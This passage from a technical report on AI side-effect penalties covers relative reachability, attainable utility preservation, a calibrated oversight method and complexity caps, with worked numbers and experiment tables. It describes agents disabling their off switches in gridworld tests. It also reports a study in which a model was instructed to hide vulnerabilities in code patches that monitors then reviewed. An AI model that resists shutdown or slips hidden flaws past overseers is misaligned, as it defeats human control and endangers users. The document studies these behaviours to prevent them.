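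The most obvious baseline is the starting state, meaning the state of the world when the agent begins its task. This works if only the agent changes the world. But suppose a dish in a sushi restaurant is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

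The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

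The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. It comes from work on attainable utility preservation, a related method that penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next baseline also has it off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline doesn't account well for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers can deal with this by simulating what would happen from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and comparing the results. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase when it lets go.

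Even this does not cover every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does give it a reason, because it uses a world where the agent never opened the door and the vase stays intact.

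Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. A car on a winding road will crash at almost any moment if the driver stops steering, and an agent whose actions are compared with a crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. An expert could write a safe default policy for some tasks, but this takes time and is not always possible.

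### Relative reachability on a small grid

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If the agent can never return, the penalty is 1, its maximum. This penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has to take one irreversible action has no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability looks at all the states the agent could still get to. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which in the simplest version is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. Then

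d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Gains do not count.

Take a grid of six squares with a vase in the middle of the top row:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent breaks the vase if it steps on that square. There are 11 possible states: five with the vase intact and the agent on one of the other squares, and six with the vase broken and the agent anywhere. From the start, the agent can reach all 11. After breaking the vase it can reach only six, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes around through the bottom row, it can still reach all 11 and the penalty is zero.

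Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points per move and the task ends at the goal. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes four, so the direct route scores 0.2 points more before any impact penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent loses 0.45β after each of the two moves on the direct route, or 0.91β in total, so it takes the detour if β is above about 0.22. Now suppose the task is to fetch something from inside the vase, worth 1 point. Breaking the vase takes one move and scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.45β, which is positive if β is below about 2. With β between about 0.22 and 2, the agent therefore breaks the vase only when the task requires it.

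The penalty increases with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases and four states, in which breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable and breaking both makes three-quarters unreachable. In general, breaking k vases makes a share 1 − 2^-k of the states unreachable, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Designers could give some states more weight than others, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

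In a discounted version, the reachability of y from x is γ^n, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state that is 20 steps away has a reachability of about 0.82. The agent then receives a small penalty for changes it could reverse and a much larger one for changes it could not.

### Results in gridworlds

The 2018 experiments trained simple agents on small grids. In addition to the sushi and the vase on the belt, one test had a box that blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good, while a slightly longer one pushed it somewhere the agent could still move it. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. These are the results for relative reachability:

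| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Keep the rescued vase off the belt | Passed | Failed if discounted, passed if not | Passed |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Leave the off switch alone | Passed | Failed | Not tested |

The simpler measure, based only on the agent's ability to return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. The agent cannot restore the starting position whichever way it pushes the box, so both routes receive the same penalty.

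The agent disables the off-switch because the penalty ignores gains in the states the agent can reach. In the baseline world the switch stops the agent, so disabling it only adds to those states. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a penalty on both gains and losses. With this penalty and the inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt, even without discounting.

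An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the belt test. Those two tests mainly check whether a penalty creates new problems, and only the box test shows it preventing damage that an ordinary agent would do. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers chose the β that gave the best true performance, which a real designer could not observe, and used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

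### Preserving future tasks

The 2020 paper argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across the room cannot put flowers in it afterwards. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state.

This bonus alone would lead to interference, since a customer who eats the sushi makes every future task involving that sushi impossible. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the bonus for a future task is proportional to

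γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the real agent would need and n′ the number the reference agent would need. If the customer eats the sushi in the baseline world, n′ is infinite for any task that needs it, and saving the sushi earns nothing. Suppose instead that the reference agent could put flowers in the vase in five steps. With γ = 0.99, the task is worth 0.95 to an agent that has left the vase alone and nothing to one that has broken it. An agent that has moved the vase closer, and could finish in two steps, still gets only 0.95.

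The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere, which exists if an agent with no task could earn a higher bonus through some other behaviour than by following the baseline policy. The reference agent removes this incentive in deterministic worlds because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so no behaviour can earn more than the baseline. Without the reference agent, the incentive is hard to avoid. For example, in a two-state world where the sushi is uneaten until the customer eats it, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains by stopping the customer unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the eaten state as the uneaten one.

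In deterministic worlds, this method creates the same incentives as discounted relative reachability. The main change is that it goes back from the stepwise baseline to inaction from the start, because of the open-door example.

The experiments counted unwanted events per episode. In the vase test, the vase stood on the shortest path. The coin tests had two or three boxes, and the agent could get these boxes stuck while it collected coins.

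| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

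The exact method avoided every side effect in the tests it could run. The neural network estimate could handle the largest test, but it still left about one box stuck per episode.

The proof does not cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking into the room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in that 10% of cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To get both right, it would have to compare the results of its actions with what would have happened on that occasion without them, not with an average. A simulator can find this out by replaying the same random numbers, but nobody can do this in the real world.

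### What the agent should undo

Going back to the inaction baseline means that the agent closes the door, but it also puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose leaving this problem to the task reward. If the agent earned a reward for every moment the vase stayed intact, and not just for taking it off the belt, it would lose by putting it back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

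- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough for the agent to pursue the finished state and ignore its side effects.
- Many tasks have no clear point of completion, and the reward comes in gradually.
- An agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest distinguishing the consequences of the completed task, which the agent should leave in place, from the effects of steps along the way, which it may undo. A designer could use a causal diagram of the environment to identify which states follow from the goal. This covers tasks with a definite goal, if somebody can draw the diagram, but they leave the general case open.

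The inaction baseline gets worse the longer an agent runs. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna noted that a continuously running agent has to compare the present with a world in which it never acted, which becomes less and less relevant. She considered resetting the baseline after each completed subtask, but called the idea ad hoc and thought there might be no elegant answer. Naiff and Goel see some merit in a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. Such an agent would close the door behind it, but would not try to reverse changes from years ago that people have since come to rely on. It would miss any effects that appear after the period ends.

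### Large changes that do no harm

In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes the weather, so an agent that compares the results of acting with those of doing nothing will find enormous differences whatever it does. Lindner and colleagues argue that a strong penalty on these differences stops the agent from acting at all, while one weak enough to let it act may be too weak to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, since a more capable agent can foresee more of the consequences of moving around a room. Using a coarser description of the world may not help, because changes in the weather show up in coarse descriptions too, and an advanced AI might develop a finer description of its own.

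Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, though they knew of no method that had put this into practice. If the agent averages over all the outside disturbances that could affect the weather, its own small contribution mostly disappears. Averaging offers less protection against an agent that deliberately exploits chaos. If an agent could work out which small action would cause a hurricane, taking that action would shift the probabilities, but only a measure that gave enough weight to hurricanes would penalise it heavily.

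The size of a change does not show whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of oxygen. The AI would prefer the toxic one, and changing the penalty's strength, β, would not help, because the lighter waste would always receive the smaller penalty. The same penalty could discourage an AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

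Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. She discussed the example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special in some way. Counting reachable states cannot show whether it was. She also warned that an impact measure that appeared to work might lead developers to leave out better safeguards.

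If designers have to teach the AI what people care about anyway, they might as well teach it the whole goal. Naiff and Goel reply that impact should be easier to learn. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event, and an AI that overestimates its impact becomes less useful but not dangerous. That is reasonable for an AI that can choose to do nothing, but the AI in the chemical plant example has to choose a reaction for the plant to run, and overestimating the impact of oxygen would push it towards the toxic one.

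## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact using a short list of goals, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states. AUP penalises an action for any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Alexander Turner introduced the idea in the essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) turned it into a learning algorithm and tested it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

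### The penalty

The designer gives the agent its ordinary task reward and a set of auxiliary goals. The agent earns nothing for achieving the auxiliary goals, which serve only to measure its impact. For each auxiliary goal i and each available action a, let A_i(a) be the attainable utility. This is the highest total reward for goal i that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Let ∅ be the null action, which means doing nothing for one step. Then

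penalty(a) = Σ |A_i(a) − A_i(∅)|

scale = Σ A_i(∅)

AUP reward = task reward − β · penalty(a) / scale

The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten, but the scale term cancels this out.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three auxiliary goals, and β is 0.67. The columns for the goals show their attainable utilities after each action.

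| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Penalty / scale | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedge a crate in a corner | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Pick up a master key | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Finish the task, which ends the episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0.67 |

The penalty for the key is larger than for the crate, even though the key makes every goal easier. Finishing the task incurs the full penalty of 0.67 because the agent can't pursue anything afterwards. If the task is worth 1 point, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing. If β were above 1, it would never finish.

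Turner's essay used a different scale. The designer would build a device that makes one paperclip with very little energy, count the impact of switching it on as one unit, and limit the agent to a set number of units.

### Why random goals might protect unstated interests

Turner and his co-authors expect designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it when they see mistakes. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has written down yet.

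They hope that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken machinery hinders every goal that needs the machinery. If this is true in general, much of the damage to the correct goal will show up as changes in the agent's ability to pursue even randomly chosen goals.

AUP measures what the agent could achieve as a stand-in for what designers care about, which is what people can achieve. Turner's essay uses this stand-in because people's abilities are harder to define. As a result, an agent that poisons a lake receives no penalty if the lake has no bearing on any of its auxiliary goals.

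### Why gains cost as much as losses

An agent can have a large impact by using up resources or by acquiring them. Turning the planet into paperclips leaves little for any other purpose. Developing a powerful, general-purpose optimisation algorithm makes almost every goal easier to achieve, which the essay also counts as high impact. Naiff and Goel note that an agent preserving attainable utilities has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself.

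The essay supports this with a theorem that if the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, any action that changes how well the agent could pursue its own goal must also change how well it could pursue at least one other. An action that makes some favourable course of events easier to achieve helps every goal that ranks those events highly. The theorem doesn't cover the short lists of goals that a real agent would use.

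The clearest case is the off-switch test, which relative reachability failed because it ignored gains. If an agent expects people to switch it off, its attainable utilities after the null action are close to zero. Disabling the switch would raise all of them, so AUP penalises it heavily. AUP also penalises an agent for switching itself off when nobody else was going to.

The formula can miss this if it compares outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1 point instead of about 250. Turner and his co-authors fix this by simulating further steps of inaction, as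 with the vase dropped from a building.

### Results on five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent had to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good
- bumping into a person
- disabling its off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

In each trial, the researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agents learned to pursue these goals over 6,000 practice episodes. Most versions then used a perfect simulator to look nine steps ahead.

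| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP | None |
| AUP without the simulator | Off switch |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Off switch |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

In the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated across goals, since otherwise the agent would need an enormous number of random goals to include one that ruled out the damage. But the grids had only dozens of states, so whatever the agent broke had a good chance of affecting a random goal.

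The random goals may not explain AUP's lead over relative reachability. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it penalised gains and used the stepwise baseline. They thought AUP's main advantage was that it should scale better, because the agent has to learn about each auxiliary goal rather than each pair of states.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP in a much larger setting, SafeLife. Its tasks are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by creating or destroying certain cells, and small disturbances can spread unpredictably. Green cells don't affect the reward, so the researchers used damage to them as a hidden measure of side effects, comparing the green cells at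 the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

With billions of possible states, an agent would need far too much practice to learn a goal that gives every state its own random reward. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward and usually another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

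The researchers compared AUP with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, lower reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
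| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty reduced side effects well in the three tasks where little changed without the agent, but it also punished harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could move back. AUP charges little for these. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can go from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most

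(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With the value of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this is 1 point for a change the agent can undo in one step and about 8.8 points for ten steps, out of a possible 33.

The researchers were surprised that a single auxiliary goal worked so well and that four or eight goals did worse, even though adding goals had helped in the small grids. They had no firm explanation for either result. When they replaced the neural network's number with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random yellow cells but hardly at all in the others. The choice of auxiliary goal therefore matters more than the small grids suggested.

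The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although in that test agents trained with any of the AUP settings still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty. None of the tasks gave the agent an off switch to disable or a way to gain power over people, so the SafeLife results support AUP as a way to avoid ordinary damage but do not test the claim about power-seeking.

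### Adjusting the penalty during use

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to choose β by hand. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while the agent is working. They also replace attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which could be smaller language models or simple safety checks. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, repeats four steps:

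1. The agent scores several possible actions by how useful they are. One of them is a baseline action that designers consider safe, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty is the total absolute difference between its overseer scores and those of the baseline action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness score minus β times the penalty.
4. The system observes how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes β by (step size) × (harm − target).

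With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 5%, a fully harmful action raises β by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one fully harmful action, so β has no net change when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target.

The paper proves a limit on the average harm over the first n decisions. Let β₀ be the starting weight and β_safe a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. Then

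average harm ≤ target + [(β_safe − β₀) / (step size) + 1] / n

The proof uses β as a running record of harm above the target. Once β reaches β_safe, the agent takes only baseline actions, which the theorem assumes are harmless. β can therefore never rise more than one step size above β_safe, which also limits the total excess harm. If β_safe is 3, β₀ is 0 and the step size is 0.3, average harm can exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 1.1 points after 1,000.

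The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires accurate reports of harm, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from the baseline action. Poor overseers make the agent less useful but do not break the guarantee. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, β has to become very large before the agent avoids that action.

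### What the calibrated penalty achieved

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline action. For about half of the issues, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to hide a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

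| Rule | Patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the lowest-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the highest-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but the gain in solved issues was small. Ignoring the overseers and randomly using the highest-effort patch 9% of the time, and the lowest-effort patch otherwise, would also result in a vulnerable patch about 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of the issues, compared with 14.3% for the calibrated method. Most of the safety in this test therefore came from limiting how often the agent used the highest-effort patch, rather than from the overseers' ability to spot vulnerabilities. However, setting the right rate for random choice requires knowing in advance how often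 the highest-effort patch is vulnerable.

The calibrated method also adapts when that rate changes. In another test, the share of highest-effort patches with a planted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% and later fell back. With a 5% target, the method let through 6.1% while the share was high, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

Overman and Bayati also used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. In the other, a 10% target reduced them from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent kept only 76% of its reward.

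A final test compared the adjustable penalty with AUP at a fixed β, on a grid where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons. At almost the same overall rate of harm (about 23% of steps), the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable penalty, compared with 62 with the fixed one. The fixed penalty made the agent too cautious in winter, when there was little wildlife to harm.

The method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. It raises β only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first harmful action is irreversible. A long run of harmless actions also keeps lowering β, so the agent becomes less cautious until something goes wrong. This is reasonable for coding mistakes that people can fix, but not for the kind of power-seeking that AUP aims to prevent. Even in coding, people may discover a vulnerability late or never, whereas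 the researchers knew which patches were vulnerable because they had planted the flaws themselves.

### Disputes about the goals and the null action

Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, argued in a forum discussion that random auxiliary goals would fail in the real world because most would concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Almost any action would then receive a large penalty. She suggested choosing goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, which should still be easier than specifying human values completely.

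Turner replied that AUP does not measure changes in the state of the world. He suspected that it works because power helps with almost every goal, so a gain in power shows up even when the auxiliary goals are meaningless. He asked whether Krakovna's objection would apply if the agent's only auxiliary goal was to stay switched on, and she agreed that it would not. But an agent with only that auxiliary goal would have no reason to avoid breaking a vase, so Turner's reply is more convincing for power-seeking than for ordinary side effects.

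Krakovna was less worried about chaos, provided designers found a good set of auxiliary goals. An agent in a chaotic world can never return to exactly the same state, but it can still preserve its options. If one auxiliary goal is to have intact vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve, even if every air molecule has also moved.

AUP also needs a null action that is safe and always available. Doing nothing can be disastrous, as with the car on the winding road, and some environments, such as the MACHIAVELLI games, have no null action. For those games, Overman and Bayati instead used whichever action had the fewest ethical violations according to a language model, and they used the same model's judgements to measure how much harm the agent had done. This works for an experiment, but a designer who could reliably identify the least harmful action in every situation would already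 have solved much of the problem.

### How much an agent can do without gaining power

Turner accepts that AUP would hold back a well-intentioned agent as much as a dangerous one. For example, designers could not ask an AUP agent to protect the world from other AIs, because that would take a lot of power. Krakovna and another critic both expected that using a measure independent of human values to prevent catastrophes would make the AI much less useful.

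Turner answers that most realistic tasks have good solutions that need little extra power. A paperclip company's AI could make production more efficient without building lots of factories or copying itself. Designers could start with a very large β and lower it until the agent does something useful, an approach Armstrong and Levinstein also considered. Turner argues that this is safe if a catastrophe requires, say, ten times as much power as a reasonable plan.

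Suppose a reasonable plan scores 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan scores 1 and has an impact of 10. The agent prefers the reasonable plan to doing nothing once β falls below 0.5, but it prefers the catastrophic plan to the reasonable one only once β falls below about 0.056. Designers who start with a high β and repeatedly halve it would therefore reach the safe range before the dangerous one. The argument depends on the measure giving the catastrophic plan a much higher impact. It would fail if the agent could gain power that the measure didn't detect, perhaps by building a separate successor.

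Turner also proposed a version for very capable agents that penalises them for becoming better able to achieve their own goal. It relies on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that goals misaligned with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If this is true, an agent that doesn't gain much power will not cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal.

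### Turner's confidence, then and later

In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner collected the case against his own research. The problem might be intractable, or a full solution might not be useful, since knowing how to measure impact would probably not help anyone align an AI's values with people's. At the end of a later series of essays, he gave these probabilities:

| Claim | Turner's probability |
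|---|---|
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than humans | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal than gains for other goals | 65% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| If it is true, the idea behind AUP prevents catastrophe | 85% |
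| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

The third and fourth figures together imply a probability of at least 60% that the idea would prevent catastrophe if somebody could implement it exactly. Turner was much less confident that a simple formula could do this, and he acknowledged that he had not fully worked out how to turn the concept into a working design.

Turner later became more pessimistic. After he wrote a retrospective on his research, another researcher who had left the topic agreed with him that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion. Turner also wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He thought this research was better than nothing, but found it implausible that it would make the difference in solving alignment.

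## Limiting complexity relative to the reference

Attainable utility preservation needs a list of auxiliary goals, and Armstrong and Levinstein's impact measure needs a list of variables. A complexity limit needs no such list, because it caps the number of bits needed to describe an outcome to someone who already knows P. The hope is that heavy optimisation leaves patterns that ordinary behaviour would almost never produce.

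"Relative-complexity constraint" has no settled definition. It could mean a cap on the length of an outcome's description, or a cap on how much shorter that description is than the outcome's improbability would suggest. Both rules are reconstructions from algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest programs that can produce an object, and neither comes from a published safety proposal. The calculations for the 1,000-bit plans are also original to this report.

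### Capping the length of the description

The simpler rule allows an outcome o only if

K(o|P) ≤ k

Kolmogorov complexity usually applies to strings, but *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) extends it to functions, sets and distributions. Limiting complexity relative to the reference seems to capture the idea of a small change, since a world much like the expected one should have a short description relative to it.

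But a short description can cover an enormous change, as with the inverted record of coin flips.

The rule also fails against a maximiser, because "the plan with the highest proxy utility" is a short description. In the model with 1,000-bit plans, suppose a program can specify U in 200 bits. A little more code can search all the plans for the best one, so describing the best plan takes not much more than 200 bits. A plan drawn from P almost always needs about 1,000 bits. A cap of 300 bits would therefore allow the maximiser's plan and forbid nearly every plan drawn from P.

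Lowering the cap to 100 bits does not help. If the instruction "print these bits and then fill up with zeros" takes 20 bits of code, the cap still allows about 2^80 plans that consist of 80 arbitrary bits followed by zeros. If catastrophes are as common among these as among plans in general, about 2^64 of them are catastrophic. In this model, every catastrophic plan outscores every harmless one, so an agent that picks the best permitted plan still causes a catastrophe.

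The theorem by Marklund and colleagues on how much information a safe objective needs gives another reason for doubt. A plan with a short description can contain little information about people's preferences beyond what P already contains.

### Capping randomness deficiency

The other rule compares the description with the outcome's probability. It allows o only if its randomness deficiency is at most k:

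−log P(o) − K(o|P) ≤ k

An efficient code designed for P uses about −log P(o) bits to encode outcome o, so a typical sample from P has a deficiency near zero. If P describes fair coin flips, a run of 1,000 heads has a −log P(o) of 1,000 bits but can be described in perhaps 30, so its deficiency is about 970.

*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) uses randomness deficiency to detect anomalies, such as a set of sensors that all show the same idle value because their transmission has failed. Unlike an ordinary test, this method doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which patterns to look for.

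An outcome can have a high deficiency without being simple. Suppose each of 1,000 bits is independently a one with probability 10% under P. A patternless string with 500 ones takes about 1,000 bits to describe, more than a typical string from P. Its improbability is about 1,737 bits, so its deficiency, the difference between the two, is about 737 bits. A cap on deficiency can therefore also reject an AI that turns an orderly place into a random mess.

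Ordinary behaviour almost always passes. From the definition,

P(o) · 2^deficiency(o) = 2^-K(o|P)

The right-hand side sums to at most 1 over all outcomes by the Kraft inequality, which holds when no valid program is the beginning of another. The average of 2^deficiency under P is therefore at most 1, so a sample from P has a deficiency of b bits or more with probability at most 2^-b. With a cap of 100 bits, an agent that samples from P would break the rule less than once in 10^30 draws on average.

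In statistics, an e-value is a non-negative score that averages at most 1 under a hypothesis. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, where the bettor cannot expect a profit if the hypothesis is true. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026) describes one form of deficiency as a universal version of e-values. Ebtekar and colleagues state the matching theorem that 2^deficiency is at least a constant times any other e-value that a program can approximate from below. The constant depends on the e-value and is smaller for complicated ones.

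When P is uniform over a finite set, a low deficiency means that the claim that the outcome was drawn at random can't be refuted by pointing to a simply described property that most members of the set have and the outcome lacks (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*). The property must be simple to describe because every outcome x lacks the property of not being x, which all other members of the set have.

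### Which events a deficiency cap rules out

Designers care about kinds of outcome, such as any in which the AI seizes control. Let E be an event, meaning a set of outcomes. Every outcome in E has a deficiency of at least

log 1/P(E) − K(E|P) − c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The general argument here is original, but it uses only a standard coding step. *Algorithmic Chaos* uses this step for finite sets, where a program can identify a member by its position in a list. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a version of the bound for uniform distributions, with a small extra error term.

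To describe any outcome o in E, a program can do the following:

1. Describe E, which takes K(E|P) bits.
2. Use P and E to calculate the distribution over outcomes within E, where o has probability P(o)/P(E).
3. Pick out o with an efficient code for that distribution, which takes about −log P(o) + log P(E) bits.

The shortest description of o can't be longer than this one, apart from a constant for the connecting code. Therefore

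K(o|P) ≤ K(E|P) − log P(o) + log P(E) + c

and subtracting both sides from −log P(o) gives the bound. The argument assumes that a program can tell which outcomes belong to E and calculate P(E). Another route goes through the theorem on e-values. A score of 1/P(E) inside E and zero outside it averages exactly 1 under P, so it is an e-value, and the deficiency must be almost as large as its logarithm.

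It follows that a cap of k excludes the whole of E if

log 1/P(E) > k + K(E|P) + c

The guarantee covers only events that are very improbable for their simplicity. With k = 100, an event that takes 50 bits to describe must have a probability below 2^-150, even ignoring c. A one-in-a-million accident has an improbability of only 20 bits, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The cap is more useful against a long series of lucky results. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 trades, each of which has an even chance of making money under P, independently of the others. Ebtekar and colleagues give a lower bound on the deficiency of such a record, which depends mainly on the number of successes. Leaving out the smaller terms, it is as follows:

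| Profitable trades | Deficiency of at least |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 bits |
| 600 | 29 bits |
| 700 | 119 bits |
| 800 | 278 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits |

A cap of 100 bits would limit the AI to a success rate of about 68%, whether it had manipulated the market or simply understood it better than anyone else. The cap would also forbid losing 700 trades, which is just as unlikely under P as winning 700.

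### The 1,000-bit plans again

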